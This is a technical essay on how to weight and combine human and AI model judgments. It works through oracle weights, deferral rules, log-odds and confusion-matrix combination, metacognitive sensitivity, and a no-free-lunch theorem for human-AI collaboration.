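Suppose the model's estimate is 40, the human's is 60 and the outcome is 55. The best weight on the human's estimate is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so the combined judgment is 0.75·60 + 0.25·40 = 55 and the loss is zero. If the formula gives a value below 0, the best allowed weight is 0, and if it gives a value above 1, the best allowed weight is 1. For example, if the outcome is 70, the formula gives 1.5, so the weight is 1 and the combined judgment is the human's 60.

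This is an oracle weight, meaning that computing it requires knowing the outcome. Someone who already knew that the outcome was 55 would not need the estimates of 40 and 60.

The simulations appear to use these weights. Rastogi and colleagues don't print a formula for them, but they give every case its own free weight and choose the weights on the same test cases they use for scoring. That amounts to fitting 2,000 weights to 2,000 outcomes. The 2022 version defined the weight as a function of the case's features, which would have ruled this out because the features are known before the outcome.

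The numbers support the same conclusion. One can calculate both measures from the set-up if each regression learns its coefficients almost perfectly, as it should with 8,000 cases. With oracle weights, the across-case value rises from 0.170 with no shared features to 0.192 with eight, while the within-case value falls from 0.319 to 0.231. The paper's charts show about the same ranges. Weights that used all ten features but not the outcome would give an across-case value of 0.159 and a within-case value of 0.363 at every level of overlap, so there would be no trend.

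The trend comes from the noise in the outcome. As the partners share more features, each lacks fewer of them, but the noise stays the same size and affects both of their errors. By the same arithmetic, their error correlation rises from 1/6 to 1/2. They therefore miss on the same side of the outcome more often, in 55% of cases with no shared features and 67% with eight. In these cases the oracle weight goes entirely to the nearer judgment. The trend does not reflect a growing need for deferral, because it comes from cases where both partners were wrong in the same direction and someone who knew the outcome could tell which was less wrong.

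In the second simulation, the model outputs zero for every case when α = 0. Using the human's estimates alone gives an expected loss of 2. Oracle weights give the model an average weight of 0.27 and reduce the loss to about 1.19. When the human overestimates how far the outcome is from zero, averaging the estimate with zero happens to bring it closer to the outcome, and the oracle weight sets the right amount. The paper's definition counts this as complementarity, even though the model's output contains no information about the outcome.

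Something similar probably explains the third simulation. The partners differ only in their goals, and because the noise is symmetric, the distorted goal should lead the human to nearly the same regression as the model. Suppose the human's judgment is 2.00 and the model's is 2.03. With noise of variance 1, the outcome will almost never fall between them. If it is 3.1, the oracle weight goes to the model, and if it is 1.4, it goes to the human. The across-case measure is then high and the within-case measure low, whatever the psychology behind the human's goal. The team's better score is also unsurprising, because choosing the nearer of two judgments after the outcome is known can't do worse than always using the same one.

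### What convexity costs

A case-by-case weight that doesn't depend on the outcome could still be useful. The first simulation is a good place to look for one because its set-up is simple enough to solve. The figures below are calculated from that set-up and don't appear in the paper.

In the version with no shared features, the human's judgment is the sum of the five features she has, and the model's is the sum of the other five. Each leaves out five features and the noise, so each has an expected loss of 5 + 1 = 6. Equal weights, the best fixed weights here, reduce this to 3.5.

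The weight can also vary with the two judgments. If the human says 3 and the model says −1, the best estimate of the outcome is their sum, 2, which lies between the judgments and corresponds to a human weight of 0.75. If the human says 3 and the model says 1, the best estimate is 4. No convex combination can exceed 3, so the best allowed choice is to give the human all the weight. The sum falls between the two judgments half the time and outside them the other half. A combiner can follow this rule without seeing any outcomes, and its expected loss is about 1.91, 45% lower than with equal weights.

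This is the strongest result I can find in favor of case-by-case weights in the paper's setting, but the combiner could do even better without weights.

Adding the two judgments gives the best estimate in every case, with an expected loss of 1, all of it from noise. Even the oracle weight, which is chosen with knowledge of the outcome, leaves an expected loss of 1.44, because the weighted estimate can't fall outside the range between the two judgments.

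The table extends the calculation to partners who share some features. The fourth column is for a combiner who knows the two judgments and how much information the partners share, but not the features or the outcome.

| Features shared | Either partner alone | Equal weights | Best case-by-case weight | Oracle weight | All ten features known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.91 | 1.44 | 1 |
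| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 0.78 | 1 |

Plain addition no longer works when features are shared, because it counts the shared part twice. Subtracting the forecast based on shared information, as Granger proposed, still reduces the loss to 1, but the combiner has to know that forecast.

The advantage of a varying weight almost disappears as the overlap grows. With eight shared features, a varying weight lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.47, and estimation error could easily cancel that gain for a hospital that had to estimate the rule from a modest number of records. Oracle weights have a loss of 0.78 in the bottom row, which is unachievable in practice because even someone who knew every feature and the exact formula would still have a loss of 1.

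The paper's advice about overlap also reverses when the combiner doesn't know the outcome. With no shared features, the best estimate is h + m, which falls between the two judgments half the time. With eight shared features, it is about 0.53·(h + m), very close to the plain average, and falls between them 85% of the time. The combiner should therefore blend the judgments more often as the partners' information becomes more similar. The within-case measure rises from 0.36 to 0.74 as overlap increases, whereas it falls in the published simulation.

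### The authors' defence

Rastogi and colleagues call their joint decision-maker a "theoretical idealized version" and expect a real team to be less accurate because of inefficiencies in human decision-making. They offer the simulations as a way to generate hypotheses and to compare the possible gain from a combined system with the cost of building it before anyone does so. They also invite extensions to settings where a convex combination can't capture the best decision.

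An upper limit can be useful even if nobody reaches it. If a bank found almost no gain with oracle weights, it could safely drop the idea of averaging its loan officers' estimates with a model's. But the bank would learn very little from a large gain, since oracle weights produce one even when the model outputs zero for every applicant. The limit also applies only to convex combinations, and simply adding the two estimates exceeds it when the human and the model use none of the same features.

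Human inefficiency is also only part of the reason a real team would fall short. With eight shared features, the best usable weight has nearly twice the loss of the oracle weight (1.47 against 0.78), and no improvement in how the human works would close that gap. The effect of overlap is the opposite of the one hypothesized when the combiner has to act before the outcome is known.

The 2022 version describes an experiment that should make readers cautious. Rastogi and other colleagues gave a person and a model different information for the same task. As intended, the two differed in which cases they judged accurately, but the team was about as accurate as either alone.

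### Complementarity on trees

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) puts the benefit of averaging and the benefit of hindsight into separate terms. It represents a decision process as a tree whose leaves are the judgments of people and AI systems. At each branching point, a rule combines two inputs into one. With one human and one model, there is only one branching point, and the tree adds nothing to the formula for c. With three or more participants, the order of combination matters.

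Suppose an expert, an assistant and an AI system each judge a case, and their judgments are combined in two steps with equal weights at each step. If the expert and the assistant are combined first and the AI is added last, the final weights are 1/4 for the expert, 1/4 for the assistant and 1/2 for the AI. If the assistant and the AI are combined first, the expert gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. A hospital that splits the weight equally at every step therefore gives the most influence to whoever comes last, perhaps without intending to. Ferrario proves that changing the weights at each step can offset a change of order. To restore the original weights in the second arrangement, the hospital would give the assistant 1/3 and the AI 2/3 at the first step, then give the expert 1/4 at the last.

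Ferrario also changes the standard that a team has to beat. The usual test compares the team's average loss with that of the better partner. His stricter test compares it with the average of the smaller of the two partners' losses in each case. This oracle benchmark is the average loss of someone who always knows which partner to follow, whereas the oracle weight can also mix the two judgments.

Suppose the human's losses on two cases are 0 and 4, the model's are 4 and 0, and the team's are 1 and 1. The team's average loss is 1 and each partner's is 2, so the team passes the usual test, which compares averages. It fails the stricter test, which compares the team with the better partner on each case, because that partner's loss is 0 both times. Ferrario recommends the stricter test for work where errors on single cases matter, such as diagnosis or court decisions, and accepts the usual test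 for large-scale, low-stakes decisions.

Deferral can never achieve complementarity under the stricter test. A deferral rule selects one of the two judgments in each case, so its loss is at least as large as the smaller of their two losses. Perfect deferral equals this benchmark, and a team can beat it only by producing answers that neither partner gave.

Averaging two estimates, even with a fixed weight, can be more accurate than always picking the better one. Suppose the correct figure for each of two tumour samples is 50%. On the first, the pathologist estimates 40% and the model 60%. On the second, both estimate 60%. Someone who always picks the better estimate has a squared error of 100 on each sample. An equal average has a squared error of zero on the first and 100 on the second.

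The second sample also shows a limit of weighting, because no weight can reduce the error when the human and the model give the same answer. Ferrario proves that, for a given set of cases, a fixed weight can remove only the part of the model's error that lies along its disagreement with the human. If θ is the angle between the list of the model's errors and the list of the human's differences from the model, the total squared error at the best weight is the model's total times sin²θ, provided that this weight falls between 0 and 1. In the two samples, the model's errors are (10, 10) and the differences are (−20, 0). The angle is 135° and sin²θ is 0.5, so the total squared error falls from 200 to 100.

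The best weight falls between 0 and 1 only if the human's predictions differ from the model's in a direction that corrects the model's errors, and by a large enough amount. Ferrario illustrates this with artificial human predictions and a model that predicts California house prices. When the human's differences reinforced the model's errors or were unrelated to them, it was best to put all the weight on the model. When the differences were corrective but too small, it was best to put all the weight on the human. The mixture beat the benchmark only when the corrections were large enough.

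For a data set with a single case, his formula for the best fixed weight reduces to (y − m) / (h − m), which is the oracle weight. The oracle weight is therefore a weight fitted to one case, which is a good reason not to expect it to work well for the next.

The oracle benchmark also depends on the outcome, which is a weakness. In the simulated cases with no shared features, its expected loss is 2.23. The best usable case-by-case weight beats that with 1.91, but equal weights don't. With eight shared features, the benchmark is 0.90, so even someone who knew all ten features and the exact formula would fail, with an expected loss of 1. When outcomes are noisy, failing the stricter test may be weak evidence of the team's quality.

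For yes-or-no outcomes, Ferrario proves that no rule whose result stays between the two stated probabilities can beat the oracle benchmark, as long as giving more probability to the true answer never increases the loss. Suppose a doctor estimates a 60% chance of infection and a model estimates 40%. If the patient has the infection, 60% is better than any mixture of the two, and if not, 40% is. A convex combination can still pass the usual test by having a lower average loss than either partner. To beat the oracle benchmark, a rule has to be able to go outside the range, for example by combining log-odds and amplifying the result. If the infection is as likely as not before anyone looks, and the doctor and the model each reach 80% from independent evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%, while every convex combination of their estimates is still 80%.

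## The case for weights based on confidence and type of case

An oracle weight depends on the outcome, so nobody can compute it in time to use it. But before it acts, a hospital knows what type of case it has, such as a blurred scan or a clear one, and it may know how confident the doctor and the model are. A weight that depends only on these can differ from case to case and still be computed before the decision.

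### Weights by type of case

In Donahue and colleagues' model, the team's loss on each type of case is a weighted average of the doctor's loss and the algorithm's. The model also assumes that the team's loss on a type depends only on the two partners' losses on that type. So if the doctor errs on 3% of cases and the algorithm on 5% in each of two types, the team must do equally well on both.

Write H for the human's average loss and A for the algorithm's, and suppose the algorithm is the better of the two. The team then beats both partners if

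(H − A) × (average human weight) < covariance of the human's weight with (algorithm's loss − human's loss)

The left side is the team's loss from giving weight to the weaker partner without regard to type. The right side is its gain from giving the human more weight on the types where the algorithm does relatively badly. A covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their averages, so it is large when the weight varies a lot across types and in the right direction.

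In the second and third scenarios of the disease-grading example, H is 0.75, A is 0.5 and the doctor's average weight is 0.5, so the covariance has to exceed 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The doctor's weight is 0.25 on type 1 and 0.75 on type 2, so it is always 0.25 from its average.

| Scenario | Algorithm's loss minus doctor's (type 1 / type 2) | Distance from the average of −0.25 | Covariance | Average combined loss |
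|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.65 / 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.10 = 0.525 |
| 3 | −0.95 / 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 | 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.175 = 0.45 |

The weights in scenario 2 favor the better partner on each type, but not strongly enough. Because the combined loss in this model is a weighted average of the two partners' losses, the best weight on any type is always 0 or 1. If the hospital gave every type 1 patient to the algorithm and every type 2 patient to the doctors, the average loss would be (0.35 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.425, which is lower than the algorithm's 0.5. Donahue and colleagues accept that always picking the better partner is the best possible rule here, but doubt that it describes how people use advice.

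The same result is possible when both partners do worse on the same type of case. In another of the paper's examples, the doctor's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights as before, the combined loss is again 0.45.

A constant weight does not covary with anything, so it can never produce complementarity in this model. Averaging the judgments themselves can still produce it, because opposite errors cancel.

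A hospital can use both sources of gain by computing a separate Bates and Granger weight for each type of case. Suppose two types of tumour sample are equally common, and a pathologist and a model make unbiased, uncorrelated errors on both. On one type, the standard deviation of the errors is 12 percentage points for the pathologist and 6 for the model. On the other type, these figures are reversed. Each partner alone has a mean squared error of 90. Weighting their estimates equally on every sample reduces it to 45, and using only the better partner's estimate on each type reduces it to 36. Giving the better partner a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2 on each type reduces it to 28.8.

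But the hospital needs paired records for every type of case. If it divides 200 records among ten types, it has about 20 to estimate each weight, and equal weights can be hard to improve on with so few.

### Adding log-odds

Confidence can vary even between cases of the same type. Suppose a doctor is 70% confident that a patient has an infection and a model is 80% confident that the patient doesn't. The doctor's odds for infection are 7 to 3 and the model's are 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 7 to 12, or about a 37% probability of infection. Adding the log-odds gives the same result, 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54. Nitzan and Paroush's voting rule uses the same idea, but bases each partner's weight on its average accuracy instead of its confidence in the case.

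We can calculate the reliance weight implied by the result, although nobody sets one here. A weighted average would also give 37% if the doctor's weight were 0.34. If the model were only 60% confident that there was no infection, the combined probability would be 61% and the doctor's implied weight would be 0.70. When the partners agree, the result can fall outside the range of their estimates, as when two estimates of 80% combined to 94% in the earlier example.

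The arithmetic assumes that the probability of infection was 50% before any assessment. Suppose instead that only 10% of patients have it, and the doctor's and the model's estimates are both 20%. Each estimate is double the starting figure, so each reflects evidence for infection. Adding their log-odds gives 6%, because it counts the low starting figure twice. Subtracting the starting log-odds once from that sum gives 36%. Granger's correction for shared forecasts works the same way.

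The rule also assumes that the partners' evidence is independent given the true answer. If the doctor and the model both reach 80% from the same laboratory result, the combined probability should still be 80%, not the 94% that the rule gives. The rule can therefore be wrong even when both partners are calibrated.

### A label from the person and a probability from the model

People often give an answer without a probability. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, work out from past cases how much the answer is worth. They use a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the person gives each answer for each true answer. The combined probability of an answer is proportional to

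(how often the person says this when that answer is true) × (the model's calibrated probability of that answer)

Suppose a doctor says "infected" for 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones, and the model gives a new patient a 30% risk of infection. If she says "infected", the combined risk is 77%, because 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 0.77. If she says "not infected", the combined risk is 9%. With two possible answers, this is equivalent to adding log-odds, and her "infected" multiplies the odds of infection by 8. The base rate of infection needs no separate correction because the model's probability already includes it.

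Combining two votes without confidence levels can't be more accurate than the better voter alone, but here the model's confidence determines whose answer is used. When the model disagrees with a person who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case, the combined decision follows the person if the model is less than 80% confident and the model if it is more than 80% confident.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of photographs that online workers had labelled. For each photograph, they picked one worker's label at random. The table shows how often each method chose the wrong label.

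| Photographs | Person | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, 10 categories | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, 16 categories, distorted | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The combination made over a third fewer errors than the person, who was the better partner in both rows. The researchers also report that as few as ten labelled examples can be enough to set the method up, which is surprisingly few for a table with 100 or 256 entries. They need so few because they start by assuming that the person is usually right and spreads mistakes evenly, then use the examples to adjust that assumption.

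The rule assumes that the person's label and the model's probabilities are independent given the true label. Kerrigan and colleagues doubt that this assumption ever holds exactly, but they found only weak dependence in these two data sets.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. For example, a doctor might be calibrated within each combination of age and symptoms, and a model within each grade of scan quality. They prove that Kerrigan's combination stays calibrated for the model's groups if the two groupings are independent given the truth. Under fairly general conditions, it does not stay calibrated for the human's groups. A confusion matrix records only average performance, so the doctor's verdict of "infected" multiplies the odds by 8 whether the infection is obvious or borderline.

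A very good model makes the double counting worse. Suppose the model already uses everything the recorded data can show about a patient, and correctly gives a 70% risk of infection. A doctor who sees only the same data, and is right 80% of the time, says the patient is infected. The rule raises the risk to 90%, although her answer adds no new information.

To test this, Nalisnick and colleagues varied an image classifier's confidence and combined each version with human labels from ImageNet-16H. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. They then used photographs of skin lesions and simulated the people with other trained models. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination when the simulated person was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version when the simulated person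 used the same image as the classifier.

The accuracy gains in the table still hold, because the rule can rank the right label first even when its probability is badly inflated. A hospital that starts treatment at a probability of 45% needs that probability to be accurate, so it has more reason to worry when its doctors and its model rely on the same information.

### Confidence from both partners

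Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, drop the independence assumption and estimate the correlation. They also ask people to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. In their model, the person and the classifier each have a hidden score for every possible label, and the true label's score is higher on average. The classifier's scores can be calculated from its probabilities, but the person's must be inferred from the chosen label and the confidence rating. From images with known labels, the method estimates how well the scores separate true labels from false ones and how strongly the person's scores correlate with the classifier's. It then computes the most probable label for each new image.

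A second opinion helps more when it is less correlated with the first. If two partners are equally able and their scores have correlation r, combining the scores multiplies the separation between true and false labels by √(2 / (1 + r)). Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Pairing a person with a classifier therefore improves the separation by about 20%, while pairing two people or two classifiers improves it by about 8%.

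The data were 4,800 distorted images, made from 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise. Padhraic Smyth, one of the researchers, told the university's news service, UCI (2022), that some participants were confident a picture showed a chair when the algorithm was confused, and that the reverse happened with other pictures. The researchers used a stricter test of complementarity than usual, requiring a person and a classifier to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. These mixed pairs often did, especially on very noisy images. The exceptions included some pairings with AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, where a second person was sometimes more useful.

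Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replace this model with a logistic regression. For a choice between two answers, each partner contributes its confidence, with a plus sign if it chose the first answer and a minus sign if it chose the second. The log-odds of the first answer are then

b₀ + b_H × (human's signed confidence) + b_M × (model's signed confidence)

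The coefficients stay fixed, but each partner's influence rises with its confidence. This is the same as plain log-odds addition when the confidence scores are log-odds, both coefficients are 1, and the starting odds are even. Fitting the coefficients to paired records can correct some of the faults of plain addition. For instance, if the two partners always repeat the same evidence, that evidence counts only once when each coefficient is 0.5.

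Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on the same noisy images, with labels from 145 people and five classifiers, and on a harder test called BrainBench. Each BrainBench item shows two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one real and one with altered results, and participants pick the real one. After exclusions, 171 neuroscientists supplied 503 judgments on 100 items. They were teamed with three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, all of which did better than the experts. Adding a human still improved every team of one, two or three language models.

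On BrainBench, experts were right 63% of the time when they reported low confidence, 67% at moderate confidence and 82% at high confidence. Weighted by log-odds, a high-confidence answer should therefore count almost three times as much as a low-confidence one. When the researchers set every confidence score to 1, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. On the noisy images, removing confidence made no detectable difference to the human–machine teams, so their gain there came from combining answers.

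The regression also took seconds to run, compared with 12 or 13 days for the Bayesian method, and was at least as accurate on BrainBench. The statistical tests should be read with some caution because they seem to treat each team as a separate observation, although the teams share people, models and items. The choice of Llama 2 also limits the result. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the models that did best on the test because a far better partner may leave a human with nothing to add. Much of the evidence for all these methods comes from one set of noisy photographs, ImageNet-16H, which every study in this group used.

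### A clinician as one more input

A more flexible method gives the human's estimate to a learning algorithm along with everything else known about the case. The algorithm can learn in which cases the estimate is worth following. Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues used this method in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur* to predict which transplant patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Their data covered 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, and 23% of the patients were readmitted.

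They measured performance by the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who returned above one who didn't, so guessing would score 50%. The human estimates scored 57.11%, the algorithm 84.00% and the combination 86.42%. On its face, this means even a human barely better than chance can improve a strong algorithm.

But the "human" estimates here come from a model. The researchers surveyed 38 clinicians, who gave 125 assessments of 83 patients, then fitted a linear formula to their answers and used its output as the human estimate for every patient. The formula has six inputs, including age, body mass index and average blood glucose, and the algorithm already had all of them. No clinician could add a "broken leg", a fact the algorithm lacked, because the clinicians saw only the recorded data and the formula captured only part of their judgment.

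One of the paper's theorems makes the gain harder to interpret. Under this theorem, the benefit of adding the human estimate depends on the part of it that the algorithm's form of model can't reproduce from the patient data. An algorithm that can add up its inputs could reproduce a linear formula exactly, so the benefit would be zero. The study's best algorithm builds its predictions from many yes-or-no splits and can only approximate a sum, so a ready-made sum may have helped it learn from a small data set. Chance may also have played a part, since each test set held only a quarter of the patients. The result supports giving the algorithm a summary of how clinicians reason, which is different from giving it a clinician's judgment of the patient.

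### Learning when to defer

All of these methods need a human judgment on every case, which is expensive. With learned deferral, a system decides from the recorded data whether to ask the human at all. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the approach to Madras and colleagues, who published it in 2018, and take the best rule from work by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. If every error costs the same, the system should hand a case to the human when

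(human's chance of being right on this case) > (model's probability for its own top answer)

If a radiologist is right on 80% of scans of a given type, the system sends her the scan when the model's top answer has a probability of 65% and lets the model decide when that probability is 95%. Her reliance weight is therefore always 0 or 1, as in the best solution to Donahue and colleagues' model, but here the system learns the relevant types of case from data.

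Training such a system is hard because deferral is an on-off choice and neural networks learn by small adjustments, so researchers have designed smooth substitutes for the true loss. Most systems since Mozannar and Sontag use one network with an output for each label and one more for deferral. Verma and Nalisnick and, separately, Cao and colleagues later redesigned these outputs to give better-calibrated estimates of the human's chance of being right.

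Madras and colleagues used the model's output in deciding when to defer to the human, while most later systems used only the features of the case. In a 2026 analysis, Nalisnick and colleagues show why the output helps. Given the model's confidence, the deferral rule only has to learn whether the human's chance of being right is above or below it.

They also identify a limit that better training can't remove. Suppose the model is right on 75% of a group of patients. The doctor knows half of them well and is right on 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. Her average is 72.5%, so a system that can't identify the patients she knows will give all of them to the model and be right 75% of the time. If it could identify them, it would leave those patients to her, give the rest to the model, and be right 85% of the time.

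A combining rule can recover that difference if the doctor judges every patient and reports her confidence honestly, because the rule then follows her when she is sure and the model when she isn't. But the hospital has to pay for her time on every case. Deferral saves that time but loses accuracy when her advantage depends on information the system doesn't have. Nalisnick and colleagues add that a deferral rule detailed enough to track a real expert may contain so much of her knowledge that the hospital no longer needs her.

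### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Combining by confidence works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative and 1 means perfect separation. Sensitivity differs from calibration. A model that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its sensitivity is only 0.5. Engineers can often repair calibration by rescaling the confidence scores, but this keeps the scores in the same order and so leaves sensitivity unchanged.

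Suppose a person is right with probability c on every case and a model is right with probability θ. The best policy is to follow the model only when its confidence is high enough that its chance of being right exceeds c. Let d be the gap between the model's average confidence on right and wrong answers, measured on the log-odds scale in standard deviations. Li and Steyvers derive

combined accuracy = c·[θ·Φ(k) + (1 − θ)·Φ(k + d)] + θ·[1 − Φ(k)]

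with k = (log-odds of c − log-odds of θ) / d − d/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(k) is the share of the model's right answers that have too little confidence to follow, and Φ(k + d) is the same share of its wrong answers. The first term therefore counts the cases where the person decides and is right, and the second counts those where the person rightly follows the model.

With perfect separation, the formula becomes θ + (1 − θ)·c. A model that is right only 55% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 55% to 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 80%. A model that is right 66% of the time but gives no useful confidence would raise the same person's accuracy only to 66%, because the best policy is to copy the model every time.

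Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen and judged which of four colours was most common. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. Each person did 100 trials with one of five simulated AIs. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for c = 0.55, the average accuracy before advice.

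| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The AI in the bottom row was the least accurate of the five, yet people who used it scored higher than those in the first three rows, and the differences were statistically significant. When the AI's sensitivity was 0.99, people scored 78% whether the AI was right 66% or 55% of the time. A hospital that chose between these AIs by accuracy alone could easily pick one that helped its doctors less.

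This advantage disappears if the person is only guessing, because they should then follow the AI every time and only its accuracy matters. The formula also assumes that people know how reliable each confidence score is. Participants could learn this because they saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, but a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient returned to hospital, or never find out.

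## The case that no combining rule is safe without paired records

Suppose a hospital knows that its doctor and its model both give calibrated probabilities, but has no record of how the two did on the same patients. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, for yes-or-no decisions, any deterministic rule for combining the two can be less accurate than the less accurate of them, unless it follows the same one nearly every time.

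### What the theorem states

The theorem covers any deterministic rule that takes the partners' stated probabilities and returns yes or no. The same probabilities must always give the same answer, and the rule can't use anything else about the case. Examples include averaging the probabilities and rounding, taking a majority vote, and following the more confident partner. The theorem assumes that every partner is calibrated and that a partner working alone answers yes when its probability is above 50%. The score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

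Peng and colleagues define two properties:

- A rule is reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate partner.
- A rule is non-collaborative if it always gives the answer of one particular partner, as long as nobody states a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When that partner says exactly 50%, the rule can answer yes or no, but it must give the same answer every time.

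By the theorem, every reliable rule is non-collaborative, even though a reliable rule only has to match the accuracy of the worse partner. So any deterministic rule that makes real use of both partners will, in some setting, be less accurate than either of them. A hospital could avoid this by tossing a coin to decide whom to follow, but its accuracy would on average be the mean of the two partners' accuracies, which can never exceed that of the better partner.

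The condition about 0 and 1 leaves one safe way to use both the doctor and the model. If a calibrated model gives a probability of exactly 1, every such patient is infected, so the hospital can follow the model even when the doctor disagrees. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in the conference version of the same paper, give the example of robot referees, which sometimes make line calls in tennis or offside calls in soccer when the algorithm is certain.

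Being nearly certain isn't enough. Suppose a model gives each of 20 patients a 95% chance of infection, and 19 of them are infected. The model is calibrated, but the uninfected patient may be the only one on whom the doctor disagrees. If so, a hospital that follows the model over the doctor at 95% will be wrong every time this changes a decision. Strictly speaking, the exception for certainty doesn't cover Meehl's broken leg either, because someone with a broken leg could still go to the cinema. Records also can't prove that a doctor is always right when she is certain. If she has been certain 60 times and right every time, her true error rate in such cases could still be as high as about 5%.

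The paper also restates the theorem as an "if and only if", but it proves only one direction, and the other is false as written. A rule could follow the doctor except when the model is certain, in which case it gives the opposite of the model's answer. This rule is non-collaborative by the definition, but it isn't reliable.

### Ten patients at two hospitals

A small example shows what calibration leaves out. North Hospital and South Hospital each have ten patients. The doctor and the model state the same probabilities of infection at both hospitals.

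| Doctor says | Model says | Patients | Infected at North | Infected at South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At North, the doctor gives five patients a 0.8 probability of infection, and four of them are infected. She gives the other five a probability of 0.4, and two of them are infected. The model's figures are the same, so both are calibrated. On her own, the doctor is right about the four infected patients she put at 0.8 and the three uninfected patients she put at 0.4, which makes seven out of ten. The model alone is also right about seven.

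When the partners disagree, one gives 0.8 and the other 0.4. The average is 0.6, so averaging gives a yes. Following the more confident partner also gives a yes, because 0.8 is further from 0.5 than 0.4. At North, neither of the patients they disagree on is infected, so both rules get only six right. Any fixed weight between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same answers, and a weight outside that range reproduces one partner's answers. But if North had paired records showing that disagreement means "not infected", it could answer no whenever the partners disagree and get eight right.

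| Rule | Right at North | Right at South |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctor, or follow the model | 7 | 7 |
| Average, or follow the more confident partner | 6 | 8 |
| Treat every disagreement as "not infected" | 8 | 6 |

The rule that works best at North is the worst of the three at South. The hospital could not have predicted this from the stated probabilities. At both hospitals, six patients are infected, both partners are calibrated, and each is right seven times. The partners also disagree equally often at both. The hospitals differ only in patients' outcomes for a given pair of probabilities, and only paired records contain that information.

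### How the proof works

Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by showing how to construct, for any rule that sometimes contradicts each partner, a setting where it performs badly. An example with 17 patients uses averaging, which gives a yes when the doctor's estimate is 0.8 and the model's is 0.4.

| Doctor says | Model says | Patients | Infected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | No |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12 | Yes |
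| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | Yes |

The doctor assigns a probability of 0.8 to 15 patients, 12 of whom are infected. The model assigns 0.4 to five patients, two of whom are infected. Both are therefore calibrated. Averaging their probabilities gives a yes for every patient and is right 14 times. The doctor is also right 14 times, but the model is right 15 times, because it errs only on the two patients in the last row.

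Adding 17 more patients with the roles of the doctor and the model swapped brings the total to 34. Averaging is right for 28 of them, and the doctor and the model are each right for 29.

The same construction works for any rule that doesn't always follow the same partner. Such a rule contradicts the doctor at some pair of probabilities and the model at another. For each of these pairs, Peng and colleagues build a group of patients in which the outcome at that pair is the opposite of the rule's answer. To keep both partners calibrated, they add the necessary number of patients for whom one partner gives the same probability as before and the other is certain. In each group, the partner the rule contradicted is more accurate than the rule, and the other partner is at least as accurate as the rule. When the two groups are combined, the rule is therefore less accurate than either partner. A separate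 construction covers the case where the favoured partner gives a probability of exactly 50%.

### How far the theorem reaches

This worst-case result shows that averaging fails in some hospital, but not that such hospitals are common. Averaging beat both partners at South, and so did the combining rule of Kerrigan and colleagues in their photograph experiments. The theorem is a reason to check a rule before relying on it, but most rules may still work well most of the time.

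The case also depends on scoring decisions as right or wrong. At both hospitals, each partner's probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.200, while their average has 0.192. Averaging therefore improves the probabilities at North even though it makes the decisions worse. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is always reliable under squared error, which follows from the squared-error identity behind the fixed weight.

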